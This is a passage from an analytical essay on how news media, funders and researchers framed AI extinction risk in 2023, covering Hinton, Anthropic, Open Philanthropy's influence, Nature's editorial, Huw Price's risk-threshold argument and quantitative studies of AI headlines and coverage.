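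The evidence of remorse is weaker. Metz wrote that a part of Hinton "now regrets his life's work", but this is a paraphrase. In the quotation that follows, Hinton consoles himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work anyway. When people asked Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Metz ends the article with "He does not say that anymore", but does not say whether guilt is the reason.

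Within hours, Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, told Fortune's readers that Hinton regretted the work he had devoted his life to, omitting the qualification "a part of him". After Hinton appeared on the CBS program 60 Minutes in October, U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) reported, also in paraphrase, that he had no regrets, because of AI's enormous potential benefits. Hinton may have changed his mind or had mixed feelings all along, but "regrets his life's work" is a poor summary of his position.

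Hinton himself objected to the Times article's account of why he left Google. He wrote on Twitter that Google had "acted very responsibly", DW reported. In later tweets, which Truth or Fiction quoted, he conceded "Maybe I over-reacted" and said he was "just correcting a nuance". The concession seems fair to Metz, who had reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year.

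Someone who gives up a job to speak is probably sincere and no longer has an employer to protect, but their prediction may still be wrong. Metz spent a few sentences on Hinton's reasons, which were that AI systems often learn unexpected behavior from their data and that people are beginning to let them run the code they write. The article gave the other side one sentence, saying that many experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. It did not explain why people who knew his work so well disagreed with him.

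TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published that fall, was less admiring. It granted that "AI Doomers" might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but said that people with other intentions were exploiting them.

### The believer in a strange subculture

In July, The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article about Stanford students who worried about rogue AI, which the Anchorage Daily News (2023) republished. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had spent nearly half a billion dollars training and recruiting people to work on the problem. It had granted more than $1.5 million to start a Stanford program on existential risk. Undergraduates who led campus groups could earn up to $80,000 a year from its new fellowship, plus $14,500 toward health insurance, and their groups could receive another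 $100,000 a year.

Tiku also quoted the plan for Stanford's AI safety group. Its organizer, Gabriel Mukobi, wanted to "funnel" the most promising students into the field and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". The plan, which comes from the group's own blog post, is good evidence of insularity.

The evidence that the movement resembles a religion is weaker. Unnamed critics in the article said its claims "can sound closer to a religion than research". One section heading is "The 'EA Kool-Aid'", an allusion to the poisoned drink in the mass deaths at Jonestown (EA stands for effective altruism). The phrase came from Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who helped teach a class on human extinction, but he had used it to say that nobody needs to drink the Kool-Aid to have genuine concerns about AI.

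Another heading, "An alternate universe", came from Luby's teaching partner, Paul Edwards, who was objecting that AI safety researchers vetted ideas on online forums instead of submitting them to expert review. His criticism is specific, and fair for a field without its own peer-reviewed conference, but the heading makes the students sound deluded.

In her own voice, Tiku called extinction from AI a "purely hypothetical risk" and the forum discussions "dorm-room musings". The main argument against the risk itself came from Edwards, who said AI could not take over enough computers to end humanity because "too many humans" would be in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. Tiku did not report a reply. She gave more space to a racist message that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written decades earlier, which has no bearing on whether people can control AI. Mukobi's group stopped giving away Bostrom's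 book after reading the message, a decision that reflects rather well on the students.

The subjects did get to reply. Mukobi, told that some people considered the movement cultish, said he understood the concern. He said he had found the extinction theory hard to believe at first, but the warnings came to seem prescient as AI improved. This suggests he wasn't acting on blind faith, though a person's account of their own conversion is not strong evidence. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that it and rogue AI had the same root, AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. This isn't always true, since a lender's program that turns away poor neighborhoods may be doing what the lender wanted. Levine made a better comparison with pandemics, which the foundation had also worked on before the coronavirus, when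 many people considered them theoretical.

Six days later, The New York Times profiled a whole company. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) described several weeks he spent inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation, before it released its chatbot Claude 2. He compared himself to a food writer who visits a trendy restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff want to talk only about food poisoning. Over lunch, an unnamed employee put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20%. Roose followed this with "Bon appétit!" and did not explain the employee's reasoning.

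Roose documented the company's ties to effective altruism thoroughly:

- Much of its early money came from wealthy technology executives connected to the movement, including Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy.
- Sam Bankman-Fried invested more than $500 million before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.
- Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and another official of the foundation sat on Anthropic's board.

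Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Roose that they rejected the movement's label but sympathized with some of its ideas.

Roose also reported a suspicion that AI companies were stoking fear to make their products sound powerful. A harder objection came from Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, who thought that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Liang's objection applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Roose put the criticisms to Dario Amodei, who made three arguments:

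- Researchers need powerful models in order to study their dangers. If Anthropic never released any, the models that people actually used would be less safe.
- Some advances that make a model more dangerous also help make it safer. A model that understands language well is better able to recognize when it is breaking its own rules.
- If everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it.

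Roose found the last of these less convincing than the others. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, and it depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure under commercial pressure. But he reported that Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out and had held it back for fear of misuse. Anthropic gave up a head start by doing so, which counts against the marketing theory, though it doesn't answer Liang. In the end Roose found the employees' anxiety reassuring, and wrote that "maybe tech could use a little more doomerism".

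### The funded lobby

In September Politico reported on the people advising Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. In March a government policy paper had described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". Less than six months later Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety and set up a taskforce. Politico attributed the shift partly to "AI Cassandras" associated with effective altruism. The name doesn't work well as an insult, because Cassandra's warnings in Greek myth were true, though nobody believed her.

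The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic, and donors connected to effective altruism funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organizations. One partner, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. A think tank with similar funding had presented Sunak's office with a paper that explored licensing for the most powerful AI models.

It is harder to show that these ties changed Sunak's mind, because the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came in the same months and could also have influenced him. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had petitioned the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. The government denied that effective altruism had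 influenced its policy. Levine denied that the movement served AI companies, and said that many groups Open Philanthropy funded supported strong regulation that the industry opposed.

Politico also wrote that effective altruists broadly believed superintelligent AI should be pursued "at all costs". The same article contradicted this claim by attributing the pause letter to an organization linked to effective altruism.

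Two of the strongest criticisms came from people who worked on extinction risk themselves. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, said that close ties had made part of the movement subservient to AI companies. He called this a "real regulatory capture story", meaning that an industry gains control of its regulators. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had objected to placing staff from existential risk organizations in government, arguing that their deep connections would make them poor regulators.

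In October Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, followed Open Philanthropy's money in the United States. His Politico article concentrated on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government, and paired each suspicion with a reply:

| What Bordelon documented | What critics suspected | The reply |
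|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, some of whom worked for senators writing AI laws | The AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress | Horizon does not select fellows for a belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices |
| RAND, a think tank, received more than $15 million in two months, and one of its researchers privately circulated a plan for licensing AI | The funder was steering advice to Congress | RAND has strict rules against influence by funders, and the plan was private because it wasn't final |
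| Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million | Licensing would protect those companies from competitors | Moskovitz will put any returns into philanthropy, and the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work |

The suspicion about staff rests on an incomplete argument, because a foundation, not AI companies, was paying the fellows. One fellow, however, had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Bordelon did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

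Bordelon checked Horizon's denial and found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy, Horizon's backer, said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

The sources also disagreed about whom licensing would help. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, which would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that built less dangerous ones. Both effects are possible, since a small company might need no license today but face a high cost when it tries to catch up with OpenAI. Bordelon noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of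 Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition is some evidence against the theory that the network was working on Anthropic's behalf.

Other writers expressed the suspicion more strongly when they retold the story. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had quoted critics who thought the arrangement concealed its backers, but he had found many of the fellows' jobs on Horizon's public website. By December, the line "The weirdos have captured Westminster" in Spiked (2023) had combined the portrayals of a lobby and a strange subculture.

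### *Nature*'s case against doomsday talk

The objection to extinction warnings also appeared in Nature, a leading scientific journal, where an editorial of 29 June urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (Nature, 2023).

The first was that talk of extinction serves technology firms, because governments that believe AI will become all-powerful compete to develop and control it. This encourages investment in the firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors added that an arms race in military AI was already under way and could cause a different kind of catastrophe.

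The editors' second argument was that talk of extinction lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted meetings such as the planned British summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk.

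The events of 2023 fit poorly with the first argument. Critics quoted in Politico complained that fear of extinction was leading politicians toward licensing, a form of regulation, and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed such fears because they might slow the technology down. A defender of the editorial could reply that licensing would displace the rules companies really dislike, such as liability for biased systems. But that differs from the editorial's claim, and it needs evidence that legislators dropped such rules in favor of licensing.

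The second argument is sounder. A discussion of AI's risks is poor if it excludes the people AI already harms, whatever the chance of extinction. Inviting more people would fix this without requiring anyone to stop talking about extinction.

Neither argument bears on whether the danger is real. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Nature's editors had dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement". In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time that August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for discussing present harms as well as extinction.

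### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price, who had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so had a stake in the subject, wrote the most detailed reply. He wrote the first version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), with the historian Matthew Connelly three weeks after the editorial. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed it into a general principle of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

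The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If the damage is a thousand times greater, the probability must be a thousand times smaller for the expected loss to stay the same.

Price's example of a broken rule came from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled". NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, but the agency's engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100.

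Price took a stricter standard from commercial aviation. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or one accident for every 12 million flights. He rounded this to one in 10 million and treated it as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. It is an upper limit because so many more lives are at stake. At those odds, the expected loss is 0.00002 lives per flight for a plane carrying 200 people, but 800 lives for a threat to eight billion people.

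The estimates people give are far above this limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and even 10% is a million times higher than one in 10 million. By Price's reasoning, someone would have to be almost certain that Hinton is wrong, and not just think it probable, to dismiss the risk.

An obvious objection is that the aviation figure comes from counting crashes, while no such record exists for superintelligent AIs. Price answered that this is a difference of degree, since NASA had no large trials of its shuttle either, and that people who cannot avoid a decision have to work with rough expert judgments.

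Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance of getting it seems to outweigh losing the wallet. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough outcome. Price conceded that the objection was reasonable, and said that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He also thought it did not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts gave were far from tiny.

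That answer works only if the experts' numbers deserve some trust, which critics such as Yann LeCun dispute. Challenger is an imperfect guide because, as Price acknowledged, Thiokol's engineers had helped design the system they warned about, whereas AI has major figures on both sides and the machines in question do not yet exist. The example also benefits from hindsight, since people forget the engineers whose warnings didn't come true. The principle therefore can't show that AI will probably kill everyone, but it does show that the editors needed a much stronger case before they called the concern "fearmongering".

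Price also objected to the editorial's attack on motives, which included comparing talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. He argued that people who make decisions about risk should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they affect the credibility of the advice. That exception matters because most readers cannot check a forecast about AI themselves and must decide whom to trust. Politico's findings about grants and investments help them decide, but a warning still deserves investigation even if the person giving it stands to profit.

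### A caution from inside the field

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge program on AI risk and governance, took the risk of extinction seriously but was also worried about the coverage. On 7 June, before the *Nature* editorial and Tiku's article, he posted "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage" on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the campaign to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon".

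He worried about the timing of the warnings. The news had given colleagues outside the field the impression that dangerous AI was close, but he thought it was most likely more than ten years away. He imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits and many of the harms that AI ethicists had predicted, with no extinction in sight. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would then look silly, and would be harder to persuade just as the danger became acute.

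Ó hÉigeartaigh advised his colleagues to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to explain why preparation had to start anyway. He also urged them not to antagonize AI ethicists, who might well appear to have been right, and to work with them on shared aims such as outside evaluation of AI systems. He warned them not to assume that everyone now agreed, because he believed most AI researchers still did not see a serious, imminent threat. Bruce Schneier had signed the extinction statement but called the risk "not something to panic over" in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023).

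One commenter on the post doubted that the warnings would look foolish. The commenter argued that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be impressive enough by 2033 that people would expect more to follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another commenter thought that people who benefited from apparently harmless AI would conclude that the doomers had cried wolf.

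By late 2026, the coverage had not gone the way Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which treated employees' fears as inside knowledge of models that were hard to control in tests. Suspicion of self-interest continued in commentary such as *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, which suggested that companies might be exaggerating their technology's power as they prepared to go public.

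## Headlines and the language of danger

The articles about Stanford's AI safety group, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy were thousands of words long, but a headline has room for about a dozen. Many people read only the headline, so its verb, or its use of the word "experts", may reach more readers than a careful paragraph further down.

### Twelve headlines about one sentence

The extinction statement is a good test case because every outlet had the same 22 words to report. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or cause. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message".

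The Center for AI Safety was itself the first to simplify the statement. The heading of its press release began with "Top AI Scientists Warn" and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The heading left out the statement's recommendation and compared the sizes of two dangers. The statement implies that extinction from AI is a "societal-scale" risk, but not that it is as large as the risk of nuclear war.

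Editors then made their own changes to headlines. On the morning of 30 May, a New York station posted the Associated Press story *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). A day later, the Alva Review-Courier, a small Oklahoma newspaper, ran almost the same opening under a milder headline, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). "Threatens" suggests that extinction is looming, while "raises risk" could describe a 1% chance.

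Several news outlets put "risk of extinction" in quotation marks in their headlines, which shows readers that the phrase came from the signers. These included The New York Times, DW (*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), ABC News (Zahn, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), and The Verge (*Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*). MPR News used the phrase without quotation marks in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023).

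Other outlets wrote that AI "could lead to" extinction: the BBC in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, Fox News in Cohen's *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (2023), and CNN in Darcy's *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* (2023). CNN's main report, Fung's *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (2023), described the event most exactly, because the event was the signing of a statement. Only the headline from the Australian broadcaster ABC, Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, went on to mention a "global priority" and so included the signers' recommendation.

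| Outlet | Who speaks | Verb | Claim | Any critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Experts | Say in new warning | AI threatens extinction | No |
| Alva Review-Courier | Experts | Say in new warning | AI raises the risk of extinction | No |
| ABC News (US), Zahn | AI leaders | Warn | AI poses a risk of extinction like pandemics and nuclear war | No |
| New York Times, Roose | Industry leaders | Warn | AI poses a risk of extinction | No |
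| DW | Top AI executives | Warn | There is a risk of extinction | No |
| MPR News | Leading experts | Warn | There is a risk of extinction | No |
| The Verge, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn* | Top AI researchers and CEOs | Warn | There is a risk of extinction | Only in the subheading |
| CNN, Fung | AI industry and researchers | Sign statement warning | There is a risk of extinction | No |
| BBC | Experts | Warn | AI could lead to extinction | No |
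| Fox News, Cohen | Experts | Warn | AI could lead to extinction | No |
| CNN, Darcy | Experts | Are warning | AI could lead to human extinction | No |
| ABC (Australia), Vincent | Tech world | Warns | The risk should be a global priority | No |

All twelve headlines contain "warn" or "warning". The signers did intend to warn people, but the word also implies that the danger exists, whereas "argue" or "claim" would have left that open.

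The headlines vary more in whom they credit, although they all report the same list of signers. Six credit "experts", four credit the industry or its leaders, and two credit both. The word "experts" obscures the fact that some signers ran companies that sell AI, while "top AI executives" leaves out Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. A reader who distrusts technology companies might have dismissed the warning under DW's headline but believed it under the BBC's.

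None of the headlines mentions a critic. The Verge's subheading came closest, with a prediction that the warning "will divide experts". The BBC reported objections early in the article itself.

The BBC article also listed four routes to disaster described on the Center's website. Two were misinformation that destabilizes society and a concentration of power that lets regimes practice pervasive surveillance. AI ethicists study both subjects, so readers could see some common ground between the two groups.

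Twelve prominent headlines from two days show how similarly newsrooms handled this statement, but not how often they ran such stories.

### Who counted as an expert

Two months earlier, in headlines about the pause letter, the "experts" had been AI ethicists and other critics of the warning:

| Subject | Outlet | Who speaks | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Reuters | AI experts | Disown a "Musk-backed campaign" |
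| Pause letter | Fox Business | Tech experts | Slam the letter |
| Pause letter | TechCrunch | Ethicists | Fire back at the letter |
| Pause letter | The Star | Critics | Call Elon Musk's letter a "hot mess" of hype |
| Hinton's departure | BBC | AI "godfather" | Warns of dangers as he quits Google |
| Hinton's departure | Neowin | Nobody | The "Godfather of AI" has departed Google |

The change was partly due to who signed. PBS noted that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter, whereas Microsoft's chief technology and science officers endorsed the extinction statement. Headline writers could present the pause letter as Musk's project, but not the extinction statement. The AI ethicists were still experts in May, as they had been in March, but in most of the twelve headlines "experts" or "leaders" meant only the people who had signed.

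A reader who saw only these headlines would have learned that famous people in AI feared the end of humanity and that AI ethicists disliked the pause letter, but not which harms worried the ethicists. None of the four headlines about the letter mentions discrimination, surveillance, or badly paid data workers.

AI ethicists offered other headlines. On 30 May, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply to the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). According to its subtitle, the greatest risks come from the people who control technology, not from the technology itself. But the reply appeared on the website of Howard's organization, fast.ai, not in a newspaper. Earlier that month, Rosemary Ajayi and other women and non-binary people who work on AI policy had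 written an open letter inviting news media to expand their coverage, which Portside's *Media Bits and Bytes* (2023) reprinted.

Timing probably contributed to the imbalance. A statement with more than 350 signatures can make headlines the morning it is released, while a lending program that discriminates may run for years and become news only when somebody sues or publishes an audit.

### The charge that the press amplified doom

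The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the press of spreading panic before the extinction statement came out. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023, she wrote that a British tabloid's "Attack of the psycho chatbot" was funny, but that prestigious outlets had now sunk to the same level. Her examples were a New York Times essay titled "If we don't master AI, it will master us" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time. She presented Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes on data centers as if it were the title.

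Both examples were opinion pieces by outside contributors. Editors are responsible for publishing them, but the pieces are weak evidence of how reporters covered AI. Weiss-Blatt's own language was no calmer than that of the people she criticized. She called the coverage "batshit crazy" and likened the people warning of extinction to doomsday cultists.

She expanded the charge in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. By then she could cite Time's cover with the words "The End of Humanity" and a headline about evil robots that rise up "like the Terminator". She argued that the press offered readers a false choice between utopia and apocalypse, gave apocalypse far more coverage, and rarely explained that many of the warnings came from effective altruism and the related rationality movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning. She wanted reporters to ask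 who was giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who paid for the work.

Her complaint about missing context is too broad, because The Washington Post, Politico and The New York Times all published long articles on effective altruism's money in 2023. It applies better to daily news reports. Neither Roose's report on the extinction statement nor the BBC's mentions who funded the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

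Weiss-Blatt relied on two studies for evidence about the coverage as a whole. One was Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, which Jem Bartholomew and Dhrumil Mehta wrote for Columbia University's Tow Center in May 2023. According to Weiss-Blatt, it found that early coverage consisted of extreme utopian and dystopian depictions. Bartholomew and Mehta counted how often online news and television mentioned chatbots and interviewed academics and journalists, but they did not measure tone. The remark about extremes came from one interviewee, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was describing how coverage of new technologies usually develops.

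The study's interviewees made serious criticisms of the coverage. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, spoke of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, thought reporters had neglected the concentration of money and power in the few companies that build chatbots. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed shrinking newsrooms that need web traffic. The study also quoted alarming headlines, including one in which the "Godfather of AI" said that AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it.

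Online coverage rose sharply in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed, Microsoft and Google announced plans for AI products. In the television data, the business channel CNBC covered chatbots more than any other channel. According to The Decoder, which summarized the study, Microsoft's announcement of ChatGPT for its search engine Bing drew more attention than any other chatbot news. These findings support the complaint of another interviewee, Subramaniam Vincent of Santa Clara University, that companies' claims about their technology tend to lead the coverage, but they don't show that talk of extinction led it.

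### What the British headlines were about

Weiss-Blatt's other source does measure headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 that mentioned AI, ChatGPT or a related term. Using the inductive approach, they sorted the headlines into themes:

| Theme | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 37% | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" (Daily Mail) |
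| Explanation | 26% | "ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video" (The Times) |
| Positive capabilities | 13% | "The AI doctor that gives you better advice than a GP" (Daily Mail) |
| Negative capabilities | 11% | "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" (The Telegraph) |
| Experiments by reporters | 4% | "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week" (The Telegraph) |
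| Humor | 4% | A stand-up routine by ChatGPT about Grimsby (Grimsby Telegraph) |
| Unclassified | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" (Liverpool Echo) |

Weiss-Blatt correctly reported that only 13% of the headlines were positive, but the other 87% were not all about doom. A quarter of all the headlines explained a product or an update. The largest theme, impending danger, made up 37% of the headlines and mixed extinction with other fears. One of its examples is about jobs, and another is about Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins did not count these fears separately, so the share of headlines about extinction could be anywhere below 37%.

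The danger theme appeared in both broadsheets and tabloids. It made up 50% of the headlines in the Daily Star, 47% in The Times and 29% in the Daily Mail, though the study had only 31 headlines from the Mail. Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

The coding has flaws. Roe and Perkins reported that The Times had no headlines about negative capabilities, but they illustrated that theme with a Times headline about a chatbot that failed a philosophy exam. They also did not report how often two coders agreed. These flaws make differences of a few percentage points unreliable, but they would not turn the 13% of headlines coded as positive into a majority.

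The number of headlines rose fivefold, from 38 in January to 195 in May, although the paper's conclusion gives the increase as threefold. Collection stopped on the day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so the study largely missed the headlines that followed.

### Warnings in 5,846 articles

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) looks beyond headlines. It uses 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles cover the six months before and the six months after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the release to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold, though the abstract calls the increase tenfold.

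They then ran software on the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI to label the kind of situation each sentence describes and the role of each participant. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, it finds a warning, identifies artists as the speakers and marks their objection as the topic. Linguists call such a situation a semantic frame. It covers only a few words, so it is much narrower than a news frame in Entman's sense, which covers the slant of a whole story.

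Warnings tripled as a share of all labels, from 0.08% before ChatGPT (37 of about 49,000) to 0.23% after it (845 of about 371,000). Language about danger in general, which includes words for weapons, crime and deception, grew more slowly. The share of articles with at least one such label in their sentences about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Software can't distinguish sentences that present AI as the danger from those that present it as protection, so two people read 200 sentences with danger language from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than three quarters of the sentences. These percentages apply only to sentences with danger language, not to AI coverage as a whole.

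Much of the increase came from specific kinds of misuse, such as email fraud and cheating on exams. Vague threats also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. When a reporter mentions "AI risks" without naming any, some people may think of email fraud and others of extinction.

The best indicator of how much the press covered extinction is how often articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, though an article can warn of extinction without using the term. About 1.9% of AI articles mentioned it in both periods, but the number rose from 15 to 100 because there were so many more articles. Someone who followed the news would therefore have seen the subject much more often.

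The same data help test another complaint in the Columbia study, that reporters described chatbots as if they could think. Such language appeared in 3.2% of the sentences before ChatGPT's release and 2.3% after. More than a fifth of the earlier cases came from a single cliché, in which AI "thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at 60. In the later period, reporters more often wrote that AI "said" something. The readers disagreed more about these sentences, with agreement of only 65% in the earlier period and 59.5% in the later one.

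Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. Their collection ended on 31 May 2023, so it included only the first two days of reporting on the extinction statement. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study that fills some of these gaps. Researchers in Manchester and Groningen examined The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT, but also more critical and nuanced coverage than earlier complaints about hype had suggested.

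### Moral language

A headline can also present AI as morally right or wrong. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper whose first author is the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, measured moral language in American media headlines. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the study covered 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI ranked higher for moral language than vaccines and genetically modified organisms, which have long faced moral opposition.

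The sharpest increase came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, months before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so neither could have caused it. The result doesn't show which moral complaint was growing, since people can condemn AI for taking artists' work, for discriminating or for endangering humanity.

*The Many Morals of AI* has a similar limitation. Its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news, but fairness also counts as caution, so an article about a biased hiring program would raise the caution score even if it never mentioned extinction.

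### Which harms got the most coverage

The most direct test of whether extinction dominated comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). One of its authors is the same Diakopoulos who had worried about "Hollywood-ification". The researchers gathered English-language articles about AI that appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarize every harm in each article and sort it into a category. They found 16,312 articles that reported harms, from 27 countries:

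| Category | Share of articles that reported harms |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Violations of law and rights, such as privacy breaches and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to thinking and emotions, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images or instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential risks, including loss of control | 7.2% |
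| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

An article could report several harms. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles that reported harm, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles that the researchers collected. Nature's editors had worried that doomsday talk was distracting people from present harms, but the news still covered them. These totals can't show whether present harms would have received more coverage without the extinction warnings.

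On 1,060 harms that two people had labeled, GPT-4o scored only 0.60 out of 1 across all categories, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. If it missed 30% of existential risks and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 10%, still well below the share for violations of law and rights.

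Mentions of existential risk varied somewhat by region and politics. They appeared in 9.0% of the European and Middle Eastern articles, the highest share of any region, and were least common in African articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries. GPT-4o performed much better with this set, scoring 0.90. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use was the most common in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. The share of articles about discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

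The American results show why a category's name can mislead:

| Category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
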